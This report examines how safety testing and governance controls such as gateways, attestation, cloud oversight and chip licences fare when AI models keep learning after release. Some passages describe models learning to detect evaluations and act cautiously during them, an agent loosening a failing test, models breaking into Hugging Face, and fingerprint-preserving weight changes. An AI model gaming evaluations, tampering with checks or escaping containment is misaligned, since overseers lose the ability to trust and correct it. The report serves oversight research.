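The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that safety testing depends on freezing the model, a step people rarely notice. A developer trains a model, freezes it, has it evaluated and then deploys it. The results apply to the deployed model because it is the one evaluators tested. If the model keeps learning after deployment, the evaluators' report no longer describes the model people use.

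The argument's example is an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, which passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and many turn out to have good reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognize evaluations and behave more cautiously during them. All of this can happen without an attacker. Constant testing would not entirely solve the problem, because if CodeBot also learned from the tests, it might just learn to pass them.

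This is convincing for a model that changes between questions, but less so for a system like Composer, because an inspector could still test its saved checkpoints, even if newer ones replaced them before the tests ended.

Suppose a developer updates a model every week and gives a safety institute the current version for a six-week evaluation. When the institute publishes its report, users have a version six updates newer. If the institute immediately starts evaluating that version, and does the same after every report, its latest report will always cover a version between six and twelve updates old.

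Small risks also add up. If each weekly update independently has a 1% chance of introducing a safety failure that nobody detects, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41, or 41%

For a model updated every five hours, a year contains 1,752 updates, and even a one-in-10,000 chance each time would give 16%.

Real updates are unlikely to be independent. The same team usually trains every version on similar data and checks it with the same tests, so if those tests miss a failure once, they could miss it every time. In the extreme case, either all 52 updates contain the failure or none do. The chance of having any failure is then back to 1%, but a developer who does have one releases unsafe versions all year. Dependence can also increase the risk. Each version starts from the last one's weights, so slight losses may accumulate until a harmless-looking update in month ten causes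 a failure. The 41% figure shows how risk adds up if updates are independent, but it doesn't predict how any particular service will behave.

The Oxford proposals include detailed logs of what a model has learned, and limits on how far it may drift before someone must test it again. Drift is hard to measure well because a tiny change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. Another suggestion is that researchers could identify, say, 50 internal features responsible for refusals, and check that they are still intact after every update. The tools for following such features through training were not mature when Oxford made the suggestion in January 2026.

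### Whether further training weakens refusals

Research on models that keep learning after release began with fine-tuning, where customers train an existing model a little further on their own data. By 2023, researchers had shown that about a hundred harmful examples could break a model's safety training, and that even ordinary data could weaken it. Newer experiments measure how much safety is lost and test whether methods from continual learning can prevent the loss.

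Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained LLaMA2-7B, a small open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it separately on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews and 10,000 programming tasks. None of this material was harmful. Another model then judged how often each fine-tuned version complied with harmful prompts from three collections.

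The model complied with 66.0% of them after the maths training, 46.4% after the programming training and only 6.2% after the film reviews. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this kind of loss as a structural property of fine-tuning. That may be right, but the size of the loss clearly depends on the data. A developer that had tested only with film reviews would have greatly underestimated the loss from maths or programming training.

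The most dependable remedy was to keep reminding the model of its safety training. A method called dark experience replay stores a few safety examples, together with the scores the original model gave each possible next word. During fine-tuning, it minimises:

error on the new task + λ × (change in scores on the stored examples)²

λ sets how much weight the old behaviour gets. Using just 250 stored examples reduced compliance after the maths training from 66.0% to 0.5%, and the model's maths score from 24.8% to 22%.

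Replay also helped when a tenth of the maths data was harmful, cutting compliance from 76.7% to 2.3%, but the model then refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. LeaseLens, the invented legal app, might refuse to tell a tenant what to do when locked out of a flat. With another method, compliance was 2.7% when a tenth of the data was harmful, but 55.6% when a fifth was. A developer who saw only the first result could easily overestimate how much harmful data the method can handle.

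Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of safety as ordinary catastrophic forgetting. *RefusalGuard* (2026) disputes that this is the whole explanation. In its experiments, ten harmful examples were enough to weaken the internal signals associated with refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer small model. Replaying old examples to prevent this loss makes most sense if the model is simply forgetting, but if training is damaging a particular internal structure, developers may do better to protect that structure directly.

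### Whether memory alone can do it

A model's behaviour can also become less safe while its weights stay the same, but this is hard to measure. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email assistant 1,867 messages from one employee of the energy company Enron, dating from the period before the company collapsed. The assistant's mistakes accumulated over the months, but so did those of an assistant without memory, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

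To separate the two effects, the researchers saved copies of the memory as it grew and asked the same 40 questions of each copy. They also asked an identical model with no memory. They attributed an unsafe answer to the memory only if the model without memory answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. They did not write the questions back into memory, so the test did not change it.

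Researchers tested eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, each with about 4,000 ordinary interactions and no attacker. Designs that searched widely through old records became less safe as the records accumulated, eventually giving memory-related unsafe answers to about 30–50% of the questions. For a design that favoured recent messages, the rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. In one example, the memory system combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a summary giving a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

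The researchers chose questions because they had caused trouble in a pilot, so these percentages don't estimate how often real assistants fail. A random set of questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

The team also tested commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as agents that work on a user's own computer. They planted fake passwords and checked whether the agents exposed them during 20 routine programming tasks. Exposure rose with the amount of harmless material in memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 reached 10% (two tasks) on one platform and 30% (six tasks) on another. The exact rates are uncertain with so few tasks, but the difference suggests that testing a model on one company's software may reveal little about how it behaves on another's.

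A monitor that examined the retrieved notes before the model answered caught at least 97% of the violations in the two simulated offices. It also raised roughly one false alarm for every real violation in the medical practice, and more in the university. An operator could respond to an alarm by having the model answer without memory, which would make false alarms annoying but not disastrous.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) found that misleading memories made agents substantially less safe. It tested agents with planted falsehoods, unreliable tool results and biased feedback. Fixed warnings in the agents' instructions were not enough to prevent the decline in safety.

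### Certifying a region instead of a version

If testing every update is too slow, one alternative is to prove in advance that a whole set of updates is acceptable. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) does this by calculating a permitted range around each of the current model's weights. The proof covers every combination of weights within these ranges, whatever data or training method produced the update.

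Suppose one weight is 0.50 and is allowed to range from 0.45 to 0.58. New training can move it to 0.53, but if training moves it to 0.63, the method pulls it back to 0.58. An inspector with access to the weights could check an update by comparing each weight with its limits, which would take far less time than a six-week evaluation.

Finding the region is the difficult part. The developer first chooses a measurable requirement, such as an error rate of at most 10% on a task. The method then runs test examples through the network using ranges of weights instead of single values, and calculates the worst result that any combination of weights in those ranges could produce. It enlarges the region as long as this worst result meets the requirement.

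The test examples are only a sample, so the proof also needs a margin for bad luck. If N is the number of examples and β the acceptable chance that the sample is misleading, the margin for an error rate is:

√(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

With 1,000 examples and a 5% chance of being misled, this margin is about 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the worst-case error rate on the sample would therefore have to be about 6.1% or lower.

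The method produced useful guarantees for small image classifiers. It also worked for detecting hate speech and judging sentiment in several languages, using text representations from OpenAI and other companies. In the language experiments, though, the large model stayed frozen and only a simple final layer could change, so the results fall far short of certifying a chatbot.

Safety also conflicts with learning, since a model whose weights can't change is safe from bad updates but learns nothing. In one test on handwritten digits, a model confined to its certified region reached only 20% accuracy on the next task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used some of the next task's data in advance to choose which weights to leave free, but a developer won't always know what its model will need to learn next.

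Larger networks make the problem worse, because the worst-case estimate grows more pessimistic with each layer. In a very deep model, the weights in the early layers may barely be able to change. The guarantee also covers only the requirement the developer wrote down. A certificate for detecting known kinds of hate speech would not cover a new kind. A requirement such as "refuses to help with cyberattacks" is much harder to turn into a fixed set of test examples.

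### Learning without changing the released file

A version identifier can be a file fingerprint, a short code calculated from every bit of a file. Changing even one bit will almost certainly change the code, so an inspector can use it to check whether a model's file has changed since the model was evaluated. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn new facts while its released file stays the same, so a matching fingerprint does not confirm that the model is unchanged.

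The technique relies on rounding. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight in four bits, which allows only 16 codes, along with a scale shared by a group of weights. If the permitted values include 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2, for example, any weight between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1, and that interval is the weight's cell. Running the model with 0.13 instead of 0.10 can change its answers, but the weight still rounds to 0.1.

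In-cell learning stores new information in these small differences and keeps them in a separate update file. To run the updated model, the operator adds this file to the original release. Removing the update restores the original release exactly, which makes rollback unusually clean.

With this technique, published versions of two open-weight model families, Qwen3 and Gemma, learned 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. In the largest experiment, on a model with 27 billion parameters, all of the roughly 24 billion constrained weights still rounded to their original codes.

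The cells eventually fill up. In one sequence of six updates to an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of new material it learned fell from 76% to 38%, although it kept most of what it had learned earlier. The operator can make more room by rounding the updated weights and issuing a new file, but that file has a new fingerprint. Over the full sequence, the updates also lowered the model's score on one general test of common sense by 13.7 points.

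A matching fingerprint would show an inspector only that the released file was intact. If LeaseLens's supplier used this technique to teach its model a new deposit rule, tenants would get different answers, but the fingerprint would stay the same. Liu and colleagues state that the original model's test results do not carry over to the updated one. An inspector would need fingerprints of both the release and the update, and some evidence that the server was running only those two files.

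Keeping weights inside their cells also does not guarantee good behaviour. The cells depend on how the file rounds numbers, whereas the regions in *Provably Safe Model Updates* depend on a required level of performance. In one failed run, the model lost the ability to predict ordinary text even though every weight stayed in its cell. The successful experiments taught models facts, but changes to behaviour, including harmful ones, could in principle fit in the same space.

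### Describing the training procedure

A developer that retrains constantly could also ask how often its training procedure produces a bad model. Choi and colleagues use "recipe" to mean everything that determines a training run except chance. They propose a recipe card that would state how many training runs used the recipe and how many of the resulting models fell below a required standard.

In a survey of 300 fine-tuned models, only three had documentation giving results from more than one run, and none gave a failure rate. The researchers then tested 36 recipes on detecting invented answers to questions, running each recipe 59 times for a total of 2,124 runs. In most cases, only the random seed changed between runs of the same recipe. Of the 27 recipes whose average score met the standard, 15 failed more than one time in ten. One of those 15 averaged 0.884, with most runs scoring about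 0.97 and a few doing little better than guessing.

A recipe card gives an upper limit on the true failure rate, calculated from the number of failures. If a recipe fails one time in ten, the chance of no failures in N runs is 0.9ᴺ, which first drops below 10% at N = 22. So 22 runs without a failure are enough to claim, with 90% confidence, that the recipe fails at most one time in ten. Claiming a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 such runs, and at most 1% with 99% confidence takes 459.

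In the earlier example of weekly updates, a developer that wanted strong evidence for its 1% failure rate would need 459 successful runs before the first update. That many runs is feasible for a small safety classifier that takes minutes to train, but probably not for a frontier model.

New data is an even bigger problem. One recipe had no failures in 59 runs on its original task, but 20 of 29 runs failed when the researchers used the same training procedure on dialogue. Under their definition, new data makes a new recipe, so the old card no longer applies. A model that learns from each week's users has new data every week. Its developer could rerun each update several times or define the recipe to include a changing stream of data, but the second option would need evidence that next week's users will resemble last week's.

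Recipe cards seem most useful when a company repeats nearly the same job many times, such as training a separate classifier for each customer. They can show that a procedure is too unreliable to use, but someone still has to test each model it produces.

### Rolling back weights and memories

Restoring an earlier checkpoint does not remove bad notes from memory. It would not have helped in the experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, because the weights never changed.

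Likewise, clearing a model's memory won't bring back refusals it lost during fine-tuning. If a faulty model has been writing its own notes, the operator may need to both restore the old weights and remove everything the faulty version wrote. If the developer has since trained on conversations shaped by those notes, clearing the memory alone won't undo their effect on the weights.

The developer usually has the old checkpoints, while an app maker like LeaseLens may have the memories. A single decision to restore a checkpoint also affects everyone using the model, whereas each user can have a separate memory. Resetting every user's memory to last Tuesday would remove the bad notes, but it would also remove a tenant's record of yesterday's call to the landlord.

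A more selective rollback requires knowing where each memory came from. Deleting the two severance emails would not correct the assistant's promise if the summary made from them remained. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests measuring drift against a trusted record of the facts. An operator that kept such a record could also use it to rebuild summaries after removing a bad source. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to estimate how much each retrieved memory contributed to a bad action, which could help an operator remove the memories that caused it and keep the rest.

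Speed matters because a planted memory can keep causing harm long after the attacker has gone. *MemoryGraft* (2025) found that the effects of poisoned records lasted until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory store. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore recommends separate controls on what a system may write to memory, how long it keeps each record, when it retrieves it and how it deletes it, all of which a company lacks if it can only restore old weights.

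### How far the results carry over to frontier services

The fine-tuning experiments are good evidence that harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, but poor evidence of how much it would weaken them in a frontier service. Alssum and colleagues used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and one round of customer training. A large developer can mix safety examples into every update, run many more tests and block bad answers with separate classifiers, so a 66% compliance rate in LLaMA2-7B doesn't mean that Claude or GPT would have a similar rate.

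Larger models can also have problems that small experiments miss. Malde reported that one promising training method worked on short tasks but became unstable when a model of around 120 billion parameters had to make 50 to 100 tool calls in a row. The model made more tool errors and increasingly second-guessed itself, using words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often. Trajectory found ways to reduce the problem, but a test on a small model answering single questions would not have revealed it.

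The memory results probably carry over better, because some of them come from commercial models and the basic mechanism doesn't depend on a model's size. A stronger model may be better at ignoring an irrelevant note, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase in exposed passwords. But it still showed an increase, and real users may accumulate far more than the 20,000 tokens of notes in that experiment.

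The closest thing to a full-scale test of continual learning is at Cursor, which has retrained a popular model several times a day without obviously ruining it. To learn how this affects safety, Cursor or another developer could keep a frozen copy of its model and give the frozen and learning versions the same safety tests after every update. If both versions used the same filters and memories, any growing difference between their results would come from the weights.

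## Feasibility studies: which controls could work at each layer

Cursor could already compare a frozen copy of Composer with the live one, but other proposed controls need products that cloud companies do not yet sell, or chips that nobody has built. Several researchers have tried to sort such proposals by how soon they could work. They mostly read technical documents and did not run tests, so they can show that the parts of a control exist, but not that the control would withstand someone determined to defeat it.

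### Twenty controls, fifteen already on sale

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, University of Chester, September 2026) is the broadest survey of controls on models in use. It covers 20 mechanisms: six for monitoring a service, seven for verifying claims about it and seven for restricting it.

Ansari gave each mechanism one of four ratings. "Currently deployable" means a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" means the technology exists but needs two or three more years of work. "Requires R&D" means key components are missing and may take five to ten years to develop. "Speculative" means the mechanism is only an idea.

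Fifteen mechanisms were judged currently deployable, based on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of May 22, 2026. Most are ordinary parts of an online service, such as counting tokens, logging requests, filtering answers and suspending accounts. Companies built them for billing and to prevent abuse, so a regulator could require them without waiting for new technology.

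A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones, was 0.74, and unweighted kappa was 0.53. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13, so the check is only mildly reassuring.

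Ansari also searched the documentation by keyword instead of reading it all, which is understandable given that Amazon's guide alone is about 4,800 pages long. The ratings therefore depend heavily on what the companies say they provide.

### Why a working product is not an assurance

A company's token counter may be accurate enough for billing, but a regulator looking for secret, large-scale use of a model would need more than that, because the company keeping the count might be hiding the use.

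Ansari rated 20 mechanisms against four possible adversaries: the developer, the deployer that runs the service, the user, and someone who retrains the model. Ansari considered each adversary at three levels of resources. Thirteen of the mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state.

No mechanism was rated adequate against a state-level deployer, such as a government running a model in its own data centres, and 17 were rated inadequate. Nearly all of them need the deployer's cooperation, and a government that owns the data centre can leave them out. The mechanisms also often fell short against less powerful deployers. Across all three levels of resources, only 11 of the 60 ratings against a hostile deployer were "adequate", and nine of those were for the deployer with the fewest resources.

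Three mechanisms gave partial protection against a state. Hardware proof of which model is running and digital signatures on an agent's actions both rely on secret keys that are hard to forge, though a state might obtain the keys. The third, rate limiting, was included on the grounds that a deployer still needs a commercial platform to reach customers at scale. That assessment seems generous, because a government that wants a model for its own use doesn't need customers.

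"Currently deployable" is therefore best read as "a cooperative company could do this now". The rating is still useful because hostile governments don't run most commercial services. But nobody independently checked whether the ratings hold against adversaries, who matter most for security.

### Filters, limits and suspensions

Many of the deployable controls sit in a gateway, software that a service's requests pass through on their way to the model. A gateway can identify the customer, count requests, run a safety classifier and block requests. Whoever runs the service also operates the gateway.

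A gateway acts on requests and answers, so it keeps working when the developer replaces the weights. Its classifier may still need new tests, since a new model could produce the same dangerous advice in a different form. A gateway covers only the copies of the model that run behind it.

Companies have built their filters differently. According to Ansari, Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, while Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free classifier that app makers call separately, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm. If a law required only "output filtering", each company would do something different. The law would need to specify which answers a company must check and what should happen when the filter flags one.

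Throttling limits how quickly a customer can use a model. In the documentation that Ansari examined, Anthropic allowed customers in its lowest paid tier 50 requests a minute and those in its fourth tier 4,000. Moving a customer from the higher limit to the lower would cut its maximum request rate by almost 99% without disconnecting it. A hospital could then keep checking its most urgent prescriptions while the developer investigated a problem.

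Suspension goes further than throttling by closing an account or withdrawing a model. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that a provider can do this within hours. But both measures act on the customer the provider can see. If LeaseLens, the invented legal app, buys access through a reseller, the provider may have to slow or suspend the reseller's whole account, along with every other app that depends on it.

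Retraining a model can remove refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but it doesn't remove a separate classifier, a rate limit or the provider's power to close a user's account. These outside controls remain as long as the retrained model runs on the provider's platform.

### Agent identifiers and permissions

Suppose LeaseLens adds an agent that can file a court form, pay the fee and email the landlord. The court would want to know whose agent it was and what the tenant had authorised it to do.

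One way to provide this is an identity token, a small signed record that software presents when it requests access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes tokens that name an agent's model, provider and version, and others that derive the agent's identity from its user's session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google Cloud already gives individual agents identities tied to the environment they run in, so stolen credentials do not work elsewhere.

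An identifier is more useful when it comes with limits. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that the checks on an agent should depend on what it can change and how hard the change is to undo. An agent that only summarises logs needs few checks, while one that can restart a failed physics simulation needs more, because it might get the job to finish by loosening the test that revealed the fault. The process that proposes an action should also not be the only one to approve or audit it. By this standard, LeaseLens's agent could look up the court's opening hours freely but would need the tenant's approval to file anything.

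Payment companies are building similar controls. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties a signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents. The paper proposes also checking each action against a current record of who may approve what, then issuing a single-use credential. Under this scheme, an agent authorised to pay a £50 court fee could not pay £500 or pay the fee twice.

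These controls act on an agent's credentials, and both the issuer and the organisation receiving the request can operate them. Like other permission checks, they should still work after the model's weights change. However, a token that names the model version will then be wrong unless someone updates it. An agent can also avoid the check by using a service that doesn't ask for identification.

Delegation is a harder problem. If the tenant lets LeaseLens spend £50 and its agent hires a second agent to file the form, the second agent should be able to spend no more than £50. *AI Identity* (2026) treats this narrowing of permissions at every step as essential, but finds that no standard in use can verify a chain of several delegations. The court could check the last agent's credentials, but it would have to trust that everyone earlier in the chain had acted properly.

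Permissions also fail if an agent escapes the environment that enforces them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to DeBardeleben. Such records help establish what happened, but only after containment has failed.

### Proof of the running model

Statistical tests can suggest that a service is running the wrong model. Attestation would provide more direct evidence through a signed statement from the hardware about the software it has loaded.

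A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner cannot easily inspect or alter. When a model loads into it, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the model's weights and software and signs the result with a secret key. A customer or inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one recorded at the safety evaluation. If they match, the protected area has loaded the evaluated version.

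Google, Amazon and Nvidia already supply this kind of technology, but at the time of Ansari's study none of the four vendors offered it through its ordinary model service. The study rated it near-term because the main obstacle was a product decision rather than a gap in the science. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more cautious. Most protected computing still depends on general-purpose processors, which are too limited for large models. In one set of tests that Gomes cites, the graphics chips normally used for AI were on average 12 times as fast as these processors. Nvidia has added similar protection to some of its AI chips, and this may close much of the gap.

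A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in the hardware. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but Ansari found that the cost for a frontier model was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning so that their servers can detect whether anyone altered it before sending it back. Anthropic's signatures work on its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which shows that a signature can pass through several companies. However, an outside inspector can't use the signatures to establish which model is running.

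Someone has to approve a new fingerprint after every change to the weights. Attestation also covers only what the hardware has measured, so a router, memory store or system prompt outside the protected area could still change the answer. Attestation by itself doesn't stop a dangerous model from running, because such a model can still have an accurate certificate of its identity.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

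The idea of using cloud companies to enforce AI rules comes largely from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Governments already rely on other private companies to help enforce rules. Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and airlines check passengers and can refuse to let them board. Cloud companies could do something similar because developers of frontier models need huge amounts of computing power, which they often get from a small number of these companies.

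Heim and colleagues propose four roles for companies that rent out computing power. The companies would protect model weights from theft, keep records of who used their computers, verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, and cut off customers who broke the rules.

Much of the necessary information is already in their billing systems. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days and each performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is:

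10,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 2.6×10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ operations

That is about the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. The cloud company could make this estimate without reading any of the customer's data.

Patterns of power use and network traffic can also help distinguish training from other work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody had systematically tested them on customers who were trying to disguise their work. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that a cloud company needs access to a customer's code and data to check what data the customer used or whether they ran a required safety test.

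Their proposal was for large-scale users of raw computing power. It left out services that offer ready-made models, though they thought the same roles might help there too. Ansari extends the proposal to these services but warns that the work would be different. A training run involves one large customer for weeks or months, while a model service handles vast numbers of small, often automated requests.

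That change makes privacy a much bigger problem. Heim and colleagues recognised that governments could misuse reporting rules, but expected the rules to affect only a few large companies, whose business records have less legal protection than personal data. That answer is reasonable for training runs, but it does not work for individual requests, such as a tenant asking about a deposit. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests with the surveillance of communications.

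Goemans and colleagues cite an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that customer checks would conflict with other rules, including those on privacy. They also doubt that cloud companies could legally and profitably monitor content on the necessary scale. As a compromise, an automated system could look for two warning signs, such as a request that seems dangerous and an unusual jump in computing use. Staff would inspect a few records only if both appeared and the customer's known business did not explain them. This would protect privacy better than reading everything, but it would work only while misuse remained unusual enough to notice.

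Customer checks act on an account and the computing power assigned to it, so updates to a model's weights do not affect them. Their main weakness is that no single cloud company sees all the work of a customer who uses several, and some developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover those developers too, and thought success would depend on many countries adopting the scheme. The United States took a first step in 2023 by ordering cloud companies to identify foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

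### Licences built into chips

A chip-level control would work in any data centre, whoever owned it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip. The chip generates a random number, and a licensing authority uses a secret key to sign a licence containing it. The blocks check the signature and add to the chip's usage allowance, which falls as the chip works. When it runs out, the chip stops until it gets another licence. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence.

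The blocks would need little space. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

Trust is a harder problem, because a flaw in the blocks could disable chips that people were using lawfully, and buyers would have to rely on whoever issued the licences. One answer in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is to require approval from several independent organisations. A different design puts all the checks in one extra processor inside a tamper-proof case. That processor would be easier to protect physically, but it would be a single point of failure and might slow the chip down.

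Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began at the end of 2026, the control would be in widespread use between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Checking where chips are may be possible sooner. The Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to prevent smuggling to China, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed the company could meet them. The representatives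 put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding three chip-export bills. Even if the Act's location checks become law, they will show only where a chip is, not what it is running.

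A chip licence would still work after any change to the model, because it applies to the chip regardless of which model is running. For the same reason, refusing to renew it would stop everything running on the chip, whether legal advice, medical research or cyberattacks. Refusal would also take effect slowly. If licences lasted 30 days and chips renewed them on different dates, the chips would keep running for an average of 15 days after the authority decided to stop them.

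### Downloaded models and the case for hardware controls

Platform controls work because requests pass through a platform. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account for a provider to suspend and does not have to send requests through a gateway. The user can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people could run compressed versions of many models on ordinary computers.

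Gomes argues that restricting open-weight releases could make this worse by driving people to foreign providers or informal channels that are harder to inspect. It would also hurt countries with little computing power of their own. In the research Gomes cites, only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the graphics chips used for AI. Downloading an existing model is one of the few ways other countries can adapt a capable AI system without depending on a foreign company's service.

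The alternative is to leave the weights available and put controls in the hardware. Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would create a signed record of large training runs. The most capable models would run only in approved installations, with protection against unauthorised copying. Chips would have to check in regularly, and a chip that missed a check-in would be restricted but not immediately shut down.

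Existing chips don't have these features and will remain in use for years. Gomes compares this with the phase-out of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, in which governments allowed a long transition but set stricter standards for new production. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had these features, chips without them would supply half the total after one year and an eighth after three.

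This argument is good when applied to frontier training, which needs large numbers of the newest chips, but weaker for models people have already downloaded. Old chips would supply a shrinking share of the world's computing power, but each could still run the models it runs now. The controls would therefore do more to limit future models than to recover control of existing ones.

Some computers, such as those in military or industrial systems, also have to work offline. Gomes proposes licences that a chip can check without a connection and that someone can renew by hand. Shutdowns would then be slower to take effect. A ship that spends three months at sea without a connection would need a licence lasting at least that long, so refusing to renew it might have no effect until the ship returned.

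Small models on ordinary laptops would probably remain outside the scheme, because its rules mainly cover large training runs and the most capable models. Extending licences to every personal computer would close more of the gap, but it would also give somebody the power to switch off people's computers, which seems a very big risk to take to control small models.

The companies that design and make AI chips would also have to cooperate, which Gomes considers a bigger obstacle than the engineering. It helps that there are so few of them. But Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated in roughly the time it would take to develop the controls.

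### Weekly updates and long supply chains

Frequent updates mainly weaken controls that depend on knowing which model is running, while a long chain of resellers mainly weakens controls that depend on knowing who is using the model.

| Control | If the weights change every week | If several companies resell access |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | Keeps working, but needs new tests | May differ from one route to another |
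| Throttling or suspension | Little effect | May affect every customer of a reseller |
| Customer checks | Little effect | Each company may know only the next one |
| Proof of the running model | Needs a newly approved fingerprint each week | Works only if each company passes on the proof |
| Agent permissions | Little effect, if version details stay current | No standard in use can verify the whole chain |
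| Chip licence | No effect | No effect, but stops everyone using the chip |

A model updated weekly would need 52 new fingerprints a year, and each would be useful only if an inspector could find out which tests that version had passed. Morgan (2026) proposes keeping the model version, data, settings, policies and test results in one versioned record. An operator could then roll them all back together. No one has tried this design, but its parts are ordinary record-keeping.

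Frequent updates are a bigger problem when a model is sold through resellers, because the model may change before an investigator can trace a bad answer. Suppose the investigator has to ask LeaseLens, the reseller, the cloud company and the developer in turn. If each takes three days to reply, tracing the answer takes 12 days, and even a model updated weekly will have changed by then. If the answer carried each company's identifier, the investigator could contact all four on the first day.

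A company that sits between the developer and its customers can also add controls. When customers send images to Claude models through Google's cloud, Google checks them for suspected child sexual abuse material with its own classifier, in addition to Anthropic's filters. For certain advanced Claude models, Google also keeps prompts and answers for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic can't turn these controls off, so they could still work if Anthropic's own controls failed. But they cover only requests that go through Google.

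Ansari judged that ten of the 20 mechanisms would be central tools for cloud platforms and marketplaces, seven for a national regulator, five for countries acting under an agreement and one for voluntary action by the industry. Platforms came first because they can act directly on every request they carry. This makes it attractive to place legal duties on them, though doing so would also give a few large companies more power over their customers and competitors.

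Adding a company to the supply chain removes a control when that company hides information or takes control of a copy of the model. A reseller may hide the final customer's identity from the developer. If a customer receives its own copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, the developer may be unable to monitor that copy or switch it off.

If LeaseLens moved to an open-weight model on its own server, it would lose the developer's filter, the reseller's account checks and the cloud company's monitoring. A regulator could still act against LeaseLens, and the court could still refuse a form that the tenant had not approved. But if someone copied the model to a private computer and used it only for advice, neither control would apply.
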